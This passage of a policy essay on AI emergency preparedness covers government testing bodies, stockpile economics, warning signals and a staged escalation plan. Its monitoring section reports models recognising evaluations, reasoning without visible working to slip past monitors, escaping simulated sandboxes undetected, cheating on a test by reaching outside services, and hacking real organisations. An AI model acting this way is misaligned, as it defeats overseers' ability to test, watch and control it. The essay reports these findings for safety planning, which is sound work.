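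The case supports the second reply, because the government intervened forcefully while its expert office was small and weak. Underfunding the office did not protect the industry. But the case also counts against the broader hope in the essay that better-informed governments will respond less heavily in an emergency. Better information can have that effect only if the people who make the decision see it and use it. One episode can't settle this, and a larger office with a role set out in law might have had more influence.

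The reply about supervision by elected politicians is weaker. In April the White House removed a newly chosen head of CAISI after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Congress began asking why in August. Winter and Bullock count on the White House to restrain overzealous regulators, but it made this regulator less independent and left the public with less to check. Winter and Bullock do want a law establishing the centre, and I think a law that also fixed its duties, including a duty to publish, would be a better safeguard than supervision alone.

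Some people who generally oppose regulation also support more government capacity. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market magazine City Journal, argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), an issue brief from the America First Policy Institute, proposes a part-time reserve of technologists and a special power to hire AI experts. The objection is therefore stronger against powers to restrict companies than against hiring people who understand the technology.

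### Do flexible powers weaken democratic control?

A regulator that can change a definition quickly can also do so without a vote. Agencies sometimes skip the public comment period for a new rule, which saves time but denies critics a chance to object beforehand. The US Supreme Court has recently limited how much rule-making power Congress can hand over. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the trade-off, and would keep the delegated powers narrow and make the agencies answer to elected politicians. They add that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a rushed national project.

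Narrow delegation makes sense, but a regulator who can revise the definition next year cannot assure small companies that the law will never reach them. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to SB 1047 to give that assurance. California's present law takes a middle course, with a definition set in statute and reviewed each year. A new kind of model could still go uncovered for a year or more, because legislators would have to act on the review. Another option would be to let a regulator extend the definition at once, but only for a few months unless legislators confirm the change.

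The warning about a rushed national project rests on a prediction about politics, and Winter and Bullock elsewhere advise governments not to rely on such predictions. The prediction is plausible, because officials with few options tend to use the ones they have. But a prepared government could also take over AI development, and do it more competently. Whether preparation protects democracy depends on which abilities the government acquires. A power to shut down computers is much easier to misuse against citizens than skill at testing models.

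### What exists in late 2026

The US government has ordered more capacity than it has funded. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 120 days, until early October, to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The deadline does not require any experts to be ready by then. The memorandum also calls for a test range for military and intelligence uses of AI, if funds are available. Its definition of AI incident response covers malfunctions of AI systems and attacks on them, but not harm done by a system that works as its user intends, such as one that helps somebody make a virus.

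Recruiting enough people will be difficult. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's drive to hire AI specialists brought in around 250 people in a year. The Tech Force, the Trump administration's larger successor, focuses on people early in their careers, who are less likely to have the experience an emergency would require.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would double that, although its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* reports that the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over in April. Raman, who oversees the centre from its parent institute, became acting director. By November the administration had renamed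 it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but had not appointed a permanent head. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites former officials who said the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more influence and money.

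Britain's AISI is much larger than CAISI. Its funding is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, about eight times according to the Associated Press, and roughly ten times according to Winter and Bullock, which implies a yearly budget of between $60 million and $100 million. Transformer also reports that it has more than three times the staff. Like CAISI, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that a testing body can be useful without regulatory powers if it has enough staff and access to people who have those powers.

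Britain also comes closest to capability-based planning at national scale. Its National Capabilities Assessment tests how well the whole government can respond to emergencies. The 2026 assessment, led by the Cabinet Office with help from the Government Office for Science, covered all 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a team challenged the results. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment is the only official route in Britain for preparing for a sudden AI emergency, because the national risk register treats AI as a slow-moving problem. But the government has not said who should work out which response functions such an emergency would require, so the assessment has no list of them to test.

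## What can be stockpiled for an AI emergency?

An agency that knows which response functions it needs can buy some of the supplies for them in advance, such as masks, spare pumps or computers. Stockpiling works better for items that lose their value slowly. A spare pump may stay usable for decades, a mask for about five years, and a backup of a hospital's records for a day.

### What it costs to keep a stock

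Suppose a unit costs c, storing it costs a share h of that price each year, and its shelf life is S years. Keeping one usable unit then costs c(h + 1/S) a year, because the owner has to replace 1/S of the stock annually. If storage costs 5 per cent a year and the shelf life is five years, upkeep is 25 per cent of the purchase price each year, or 1.25 times the purchase price over an expected wait of five years.

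A reserve contract is cheaper than a stockpile. The government pays a supplier, say, 10 per cent of the purchase price each year to be ready, and buys the goods only when it needs them. Over five years the fees come to half the purchase price. The government pays for the goods once in either case, so a stockpile costs three-quarters of the purchase price more per unit, but the goods are available on the first day. The stockpile is the better choice if having the unit during the delivery delay prevents harm worth more than that extra cost. Gloves for a nurse easily meet this condition, while a large computer cluster may not.

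If an item lasts only one year, upkeep over the same wait is 5.25 times the price, and the contract is far cheaper. If it lasts 20 years, the two cost the same, and the stock is better because it is available immediately. An owner can also use the oldest items in daily work and buy new ones to replace them, which leaves only the storage cost. The expected date matters less. Each year of waiting adds 0.15c to the extra cost of the stock, so that cost is 0.3c for someone who expects onset in two years and 1.5c for someone who expects it in ten.

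A contract is much less attractive if the supplier may not deliver. According to *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, the government paid £12.5 billion between February and July 2020 for equipment that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. If a contract fails and the buyer pays five times the normal unit price, c, the buyer spends an extra 4c per unit. If the chance of failure is above about 19 per cent, the expected loss is greater than the 0.75c per unit that the contract saves.

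### Which stocks would help

Spare parts for power and water systems probably lose value most slowly. They would help after a cyberattack that damaged equipment, and the same parts could be used after a flood. Holding a part that lasts 40 years costs 7.5 per cent of its price a year, less than the reserve contract. Utilities keep spares for ordinary breakdowns, but an AI-assisted attack could damage many sites at once.

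Protective equipment and medicines would help in an outbreak of an engineered virus, and governments already stockpile both for natural diseases. Some of these supplies depend more than others on guessing the threat correctly. Respirators protect against most things that spread through the air, while a smallpox vaccine does little against other diseases. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to invest in AI-accelerated vaccine discovery before AI systems can help people engineer biological weapons.

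Computers become outdated quickly because newer chips do more work for the same money. If a cluster is useful for three years, keeping one idle for five years costs about 1.9 times its price. However, defenders could use the same machines to search software for flaws, study an escaped agent or test a suspicious model, so the decision to buy them depends little on predicting the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that has its own high-security computers and can give the president emergency assessments. The enlarged center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Researchers could use such a cluster every day if the government could interrupt their work in an emergency.

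Renting computers in a crisis would be cheaper than keeping idle ones in reserve, but everyone else may want them at the same time. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress suggests using the AI companies' own machines. If automated AI research passed an agreed danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move computing from the riskiest research to safety work, defences or ordinary services. This needs no idle machines, but the thresholds must be worked out beforehand.

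Money is useful in any emergency, but US agencies often can't save it for a bad year. Annual appropriations expire at the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, as the HHS Office of Inspector General's audit of the national medical stockpile, *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), explains. In 2009, 2014 and 2020, Congress voted extra money after an emergency had begun. A fund committed in advance would remove that delay, but it couldn't buy goods that suppliers don't have.

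Drafted laws cost almost nothing to store. They could authorise officials to halt a deployment or shut down the computers an escaped agent is using, but this would do little against a virus already in circulation. Drafts also go out of date, as the cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have, unless they let a regulator update the definitions. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, warns that without prepared drafts, a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Congress already has some text to work from in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That requirement would give officials information but no power to contain an incident.

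Offline backups lose value fastest but are cheap enough to replace daily. They help after any attack that destroys or locks data, whoever carried it out. Manual procedures, such as instructions for running a water plant without its computers, stay useful until the plant changes, but only if staff practise them.

A software patch can be prepared only after someone finds the flaw, and by then it is usually better to install it than to store it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have models with strong hacking abilities within about a year, if it does not already. The Institute for Progress therefore proposes using AI to rewrite weak code in critical systems now. Remedies that already exist must also be adopted, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet finished adopting the standards that replace the weakened cryptography.

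### The American medical stockpile

Governments have little experience with AI stockpiles but a long record with medical ones. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US Strategic National Stockpile released 85 million N95 respirators, fitted masks that block most airborne particles. Manufacturers urged the government to restock immediately, but it never substantially did, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. In March 2020, officials sent out only about 12 million.

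Staff shipped supplies quickly, sending 90 per cent of those suited to the pandemic in three rounds between 11 and 24 March, the Inspector General found. The problem was what the stockpile held. It had a budget of about $600 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020), and officials gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the government had committed nearly $5 billion of ordinary funds to purchases from 2015 to 2021, mostly for anthrax and smallpox.

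Advisers had recommended leaving masks out of the stockpile because hospitals could normally buy them. That works in a local disaster, but in 2020 hospitals everywhere wanted masks at once. The health department placed its first bulk order on 12 March, and Fortune (2020) reported that large deliveries would not arrive until the end of April, after the projected peak. The same reasoning could mislead an agency that plans to rent computers on the open market during an AI emergency.

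Neglect added to the shortage. The expert group that advised on purchases did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so buyers relied on a review of the 2016 inventory. The report on a national exercise held in August 2019 predicted that foreign suppliers would fail to meet demand, but it came out in January 2020, the month of the first US COVID-19 cases. Most exercises had also assumed influenza, which doctors can recognise by its symptoms, so the stockpile had very little testing equipment for a virus that spreads without symptoms.

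The government spent $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief money on the stockpile in two fiscal years, more than it would ordinarily spend on purchases in seven. Supplies bought at the same time also expire at about the same time. If the masks bought with that money have the five-year shelf life typical of British equipment, most are now expiring or out of date.

### The British equipment stock

Britain planned its stock only for hospital use during a single 15-week wave of influenza. The National Audit Office compared the stock with officials' April 2020 estimate of daily COVID-19 demand. Its figures can also be used to calculate how long a full stock would have lasted.

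| Item | Days a full stock would have lasted | Days the actual stock would have lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Aprons | 10 | 7 |
| Eye protection | 9 | 9 |
| Gloves | 18 | 17 |
| Face masks | 40 | 41 |
| Gowns | 42 | 0 |
| Respirator masks | 65 | 67 |

The actual stock included equipment held in case Britain left the European Union without a deal, and most of the gloves came from that equipment. The figures in the last column are somewhat too high because the stock had to serve the whole United Kingdom, while the demand estimate covers only England.

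The plan was the main problem with aprons, because even a full stock would have run out in ten days. Officials had a reasonable plan for gowns but acted too slowly. According to Hallett (2026), *Module 5 Report*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings on procurement, advisers recommended in June 2019 that 20 million gowns be bought. The board overseeing purchases discussed this in October and began buying in February 2020.

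The figure for respirators is also doubtful, since it includes masks that were too old to use without testing. Hallett counts 3.8 million masks in England in January 2020, far fewer than the auditors do, and officials expected only 34 per cent of those to be usable by April. The Welsh stock had no in-date respirators of the most protective type.

Officials also struggled to distribute the equipment. England kept its whole stock in one warehouse in Merseyside, and staff had to move pallets to other sites and break them into smaller packages before anything could go to a hospital. The storage contract allowed four weeks for most of this work. Officials at first sent every hospital trust the same amount because they did not know how much each hospital already had. The plan had left social care providers to buy their own equipment, and central government supplied about 10 per cent of their estimated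 need between March and July.

The government had backed up the stock with eight reserve contracts for 6.8 million respirators and 2.5 million pairs of safety glasses. None of the suppliers delivered in full. One sent 149,000 masks late, about 2 per cent of the masks on order. Officials had checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver, but export bans and a worldwide shortage affected all the suppliers at once, so eight contracts offered little more protection than one.

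The government signed its first emergency contract with a new supplier on 22 March, but it did not hold at least one day's supply of every item until towards the end of May. A stockpile has to cover that gap of about ten weeks. Hallett recommends three months' supply for the entire health and care system. By the formula above, £2.5 billion of equipment would cost £625 million a year to keep, so the £10 billion that Britain paid above 2019 prices would have covered 16 years of upkeep. A much smaller stockpile might have been enough, since Hallett found that Britain wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion it spent on protective equipment.

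The stocks were neglected again after the crisis. Those in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were below target in late 2024 and again in June and September 2025, and gloves arrived a year after officials ordered them. Under its March 2026 strategy, the government plans to rotate stock through everyday use, which would reduce expiry and cost, but some of the improvements may not come until 2030.

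### What has to stay in use

Some preparations lose value too quickly to be worth storing. Hallett notes that governments generally can't stockpile testing equipment for a pandemic, because a new pathogen may need tests that don't exist yet. They can instead maintain laboratories, suppliers and people able to develop tests quickly. South Korea's network of public and private laboratories let it expand testing rapidly during a 2015 outbreak of the MERS virus, while England's public health agency had no plan for buying tests on a large scale.

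Tests of AI models also go out of date, because stronger models outgrow them, as Mythos Preview outgrew AISI's longest hacking tasks. If a set of tests is useful for six months, replacing and storing it costs just over twice its price every year. In practice, this requires paying a permanent team to write new tests. A test result also applies only to the model tested, so last year's assessment cannot show whether this month's model is dangerous.

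Expertise can disappear even when the staff remain. In October 2018 the US government moved its medical stockpile from one agency to another, and the Inspector General's auditors found no plan for integrating it. In the spring of 2020, stockpile staff had to take time away from the response to explain to their new colleagues how they allocated supplies. Dunton (2026) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that Hallett wants Britain's governments to keep a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement. LawAI and its partners propose a reserve corps whose members would keep working with current models in their ordinary jobs, much as stored masks can be used in hospitals before they expire. Employers would pay most of the cost.

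There may be less to stockpile for an AI emergency than for a pandemic. Akash Wasil points out in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, that pandemic threats all involve biological agents, which scientists understand fairly well, while AI emergencies could range from a terrorist's weapon to a system that escapes control.

Drills, which Wasil recommends for both, are useful only if they test the weak points. Britain's arrangements for obtaining critical care equipment were judged "robust" in a 2016 exercise. In March 2020 the country had 6,000 to 8,000 ventilators, while estimates of the ventilator beds it would need ranged from 59,000 to 138,000. Officials also had no inventory showing where the existing machines were or whether they worked.

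## How much warning can monitoring give?

An agency that has already vetted its specialists and agreed terms with developers could complete its testing team within a year. If a signal reliably came a year before onset, doing that groundwork now and completing the team after the signal would cost about half as much as building the whole team now. Officials can watch several signals, which usually appear in the order below. The earliest signals give little idea of which ability is coming, and the most specific often appear when a model already has that ability.

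| Signal | Who sees it first | When it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and investment | Investors, chip suppliers, cloud companies | Often a year or more before the model exists | Progress can speed up without it |
| Share of AI research done by AI | The developer's staff | Possibly months before a jump, though outsiders may hear a year late | Staff misjudge their own speed |
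| Tests before release | The developer, then a few invited testers | Days or weeks before release | Strong models exhaust the tests or recognise them |
| Use inside the company | The developer's staff | Weeks or months before release | Outsiders see nothing and may assume nothing has changed |
| Incidents | Whoever runs the model, or the victim | After the ability exists | People may miss them or dismiss them as accidents |
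| Wide availability | Everyone | Months after the first model had the ability | A quiet start may only mean that attackers are still learning |

The order can vary. Companies often use a model in-house before any outside tester sees it, and an incident can happen during a test.

### The earliest signals

Large data centres take a long time to build, and many people outside the AI companies can see them being built. But a developer can also make faster progress without buying computing power any faster. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. An agency that watched only data centres and chip orders would have missed the rough doubling in the company's rate of progress.

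The share of AI research done by AI is a more direct signal, and Sarma and colleagues consider it the most relevant one for sudden gains. Developers hold the best evidence, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, but even they find it hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Even a real rise in automation might not mean faster progress, since a company may need more automation just to keep its current pace.

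Outsiders also learned of the acceleration late. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast account of METR's investigation, dates the change to around October 2025. METR published its finding 13 months later. There were some earlier public hints. Zvi points out that about six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for its Opus 5.5 model.

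Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a change in a growth rate takes time to show. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking ability are eight months and 4.7 months. Those trends would take about 11 months to differ by a factor of two, so an observer whose test is accurate only to within a factor of two would need most of a year to tell them apart. A sudden step is easier to detect, because one measurement far above the trend may be enough.

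Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own development closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the company had not reached the threshold, and listed a revision of the threshold among the changes to its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared almost four months after that date. Its finding is tentative, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Still, an early-warning threshold is much less useful if the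 company and its reviewers can disagree for months about whether a model has crossed it.

### Why tests give less warning than they did

A benchmark stops being useful for monitoring once models score close to its maximum. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023, compared with about 90 per cent for human experts. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test is now of little use for comparing them. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years.

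Leaked questions can raise a model's score without any gain in ability, which could set off a false alarm, whereas a saturated test can hide a real jump. When researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Testers can write new questions and keep them secret, but they have to keep doing so. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and the cost of computing were putting pressure on testers. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's latest results on public models and warned that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

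Test results also go out of date quickly. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview soon after its launch. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version outperformed the one tested in April a month later. An agency relying on that result would have underestimated the model by the middle of May. Tests tied to public launches also miss models that companies don't release. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and outsiders learned about their performance mainly because the company had invited METR in.

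The newest difficulty is that models often recognise when they are being tested. In December, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

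A model may wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, in which a judge model examines the tested model's internal states and scores whether awareness of a test affected a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much less to trust the results. The problem is most serious for tests of how a model chooses to behave. Tests of what a model can do are affected only if it deliberately underperforms, and AISI's 96 per cent figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 did so.

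AISI also studied how well monitoring works on AI agents, where one model typically watches another's actions and written reasoning. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the model no longer needs to write that reasoning down.

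In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused the task in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards turned off, so the result reflects its ability more than its likely behaviour. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

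AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected in May. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

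### Incidents as a signal

One of AISI's hacking evaluations showed how a model can behave when a test isn't designed to measure that behavior. Staff had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage.

Such signals are useful only if somebody notices them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests and found three cases in which its models had started hacking real organisations, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. The evidence was already in the records, but nobody had been looking for it. AISI lost control of models in its own tests between 25 and 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI's disclosure. It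 published a 35-page report within a week of discovering the problem. Obsolete praises the report but asks why the institute was running such tests without better real-time monitoring so soon after a public warning.

Monitoring can warn people about an ability before it becomes widely available, but only if the first model with that ability did not already threaten them. For example, a bank could treat a closed model's test results as a warning of what criminals might soon download.

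### How many alarms are real?

Jumps are rare, so even a good monitor will raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a jump happens in 2 per cent of months, which makes the chance of at least one in a year a little over one in five. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90 per cent of jumps and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary months. Over 1,000 months, it would catch 18 of 20 jumps and raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 months. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27 per cent, would be real.

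Over ten years the agency would get about eight alarms, of which about two would be real. Suppose that halting the deployment of a model costs 50 units and averts 100 units of damage if the jump is real. Halting after a single alarm would avert only 27 units on average, so it isn't worth the cost. But calling the developer and repeating the tests might cost only 2 units, which would be worthwhile if doing so averted more than about 7.5 units in a real jump. The agency could then do this after every alarm, even though about six of the eight would be false.

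Confirmation from a second monitor can justify the expensive response. Suppose the second monitor is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's. Both would raise the alarm in about 16 of the 20 jumps but in only two or three of the 980 ordinary months, so about 87 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. Halting on a confirmed alarm would avert 87 units on average at a cost of 50. But requiring both alarms would miss almost one jump in five, compared with one in ten for a single monitor. An agency that waited for both before doing anything would therefore be unprepared more often than one that took cheap steps on the first alarm.

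The gain from a second monitor depends on its errors being independent of the first one's. If the second monitor also goes off in half of the first one's false alarms, only about 40 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. Two benchmarks with the same leaked questions could easily both raise a false alarm. A high test score and unusual activity at a cloud company are less likely to have the same innocent explanation.

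Dated forecasts can help here even if their dates are wrong, because they affect how seriously officials should take an alarm. If jumps fell in 10 per cent of months, a single alarm from the same monitor would be real two times in three. But a forecast that overstates the chance of a jump can lead officials to mistake ordinary noise for an emergency.

The accuracy figures in this example are assumptions, and real ones would be hard to get. AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating on its tests, adjusted it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by trying it on cases people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's count as a minimum. There are far fewer past capability jumps to test a monitor on. One that had caught nine out of ten jumps could, statistically, have a true success rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100.

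### Who receives the reports?

Several laws now require developers to report some of their findings to governments. California's SB 53 requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and the attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law. But SB 53 gives neither the office nor the attorney general the power to stop a model.

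The law's definition of an incident also limits the warning it provides. Only one kind of incident doesn't require harm to have happened first. In that kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's servers during a test, without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, would not necessarily count. The quarterly summaries of internal risk could provide earlier warning, but the companies write them themselves.

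New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting safety incidents. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies that are reluctant to disclose information. But the 72 hours begin only after something has gone wrong, and annual reports are too infrequent to give timely warning.

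The European Union's AI Act can give notice much earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. The notice can come before training ends, but the figure indicates only the model's size, not what it can do. Developers of the largest models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer.

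The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission is therefore the only authority in these three places that can both receive an early notice and act against a model. Its authority is weakest over models that companies use internally, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers can dispute how much of a company's private use falls under that exemption.

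### Signals in separate hands

American officials had many signs of danger before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter traced them in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Codebreakers in Washington had read a message asking the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of the harbour, but nobody passed it to the commanders in Hawaii. On the morning of the attack, a destroyer reported firing on a submarine near the harbour entrance. The admiral in charge waited for confirmation because earlier submarine reports had been false. Less than 20 minutes after the destroyer fired, army radar operators detected a large group of aircraft, and an officer assumed they were American bombers due that day.

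Either report alone could reasonably have seemed like a false alarm. Together they were close to the confirmed alarm in the example above, but the navy had one and the army had the other, and nobody compared them in time. Wohlstetter argued that the real signals were buried in "noise", a mass of information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere, and stood out only afterwards. Collecting more data is therefore not enough. She concluded that officials have to accept uncertainty and make plans that work without a clear warning, which is also the main argument for standing capacity.

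The signals about AI are at least as scattered. Developers hold the internal test scores, cloud companies can see unusual use of their machines, AISI has its own test results, and California's emergency office receives the summaries on internal use. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding to METR's November findings, acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies.

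Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want analysts to work more like financial traders than traditional technology forecasters, following many imperfect indicators in real time and looking for breaks in the trend instead of extending it. The indicators they suggest include the length of the tasks that agents can complete, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They also want developers to measure the automation of their research in a common format. A company may hesitate to do this alone because the figures could help its rivals or attract regulators, so they suggest that companies agree to do it, possibly with a government's help.

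AISI comes closest to this kind of monitoring, at least for hacking, where it spotted this year's break in the trend. METR publishes regular updates on public models, but it can see inside the companies only if they agree. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. With staff already there, METR might notice the next acceleration within weeks instead of a year, but it would need the company's permission to publish the most important evidence.

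## How should a staged response plan decide when to escalate?

A monitoring alarm is of little use if nobody has agreed how to respond. In a staged response plan, officials decide in advance for several levels of danger how to check whether a worrying test result is sound, who may act on it, which measures the law allows and how long those measures can last.

Each stage has five parts. The trigger is the observation that starts it. A named body then confirms the observation by a deadline, so that a faulty test does not set off a restriction and a slow committee does not block one. A named office has the legal authority to act, and the plan lists the measures it may take. An end condition, such as an expiry date or a new test result, ends the measures. Planners can easily forget the end condition, and it is hard to add later because people blame an official who lifts a restriction if something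 then goes wrong, but rarely blame one who keeps it for another month.

### An example with four stages

The illustrative table below covers one danger, an AI model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. No government has adopted the table, and planners would have to test its numbers.

| Stage | Trigger | Who confirms | Who decides | Measures | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer monitoring | A model completes a simulated attack on a whole company network at least once | The government's testing body, within 10 days | Head of the testing body | Monthly tests; developer reports on in-house use | 12 months without a stronger result |
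| 2. Early defence | It succeeds in half its attempts | Testing body and national cyber agency, within 7 days | Head of the cyber agency | Defenders get the model first; power, water and hospital operators get warnings; reserve experts report for duty | Operators have fixed the flaws found |
| 3. Restricted release | It succeeds against defended networks, and testers can get past its safeguards | Two testing bodies, after hearing the developer, within 72 hours | A regulator, subject to appeal in court | Only vetted users may have the model | Safeguards pass a new test, or 60 days pass without renewal |
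| 4. Emergency measures | An AI-driven attack is disrupting essential services or is clearly about to | Cyber agency and affected operators, within hours | Head of government | Developers and cloud companies must suspend the model | Services are secure again, or the legislature has not approved within 14 days |

The least disruptive measures come first because many alarms will be false. The plan requires increasingly strong confirmation up to stage 3, as mistakes become more harmful. Stage 4 requires less confirmation than stage 3 because a week of checking could do more harm than a mistake, and the 14-day limit partly makes up for the reduced scrutiny.

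Officials must also be able to start at any stage. If they had to go through the stages in order, confirming the first two could take 17 days, and a jump may leave less time than that.

AISI's test results show how soon a staged plan like this needs new tests. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on one range, which would have started stage 2 in May. But the ranges had no defenders, so they could not show whether stage 3 should follow. An agency using this plan would have to build a harder test before it could use the third trigger.

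Restricting a model also helps for only a limited time. If the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, a restriction is worth renewing for only two or three 60-day periods. After that, anyone can download a model with similar abilities, so the defensive work of stage 2 has to be finished by then.

### Dates, test results and events as triggers

A date is the easiest trigger to confirm because anyone can check whether it has passed. The White House used dates to implement its Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January,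 a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Dates suit this kind of work because somebody has to be in place to confirm a dangerous capability before one appears. But an auditor cannot use a date to decide which finding should stop a release, and the January deadline will stay the same even if a company trains a far more dangerous model next week.

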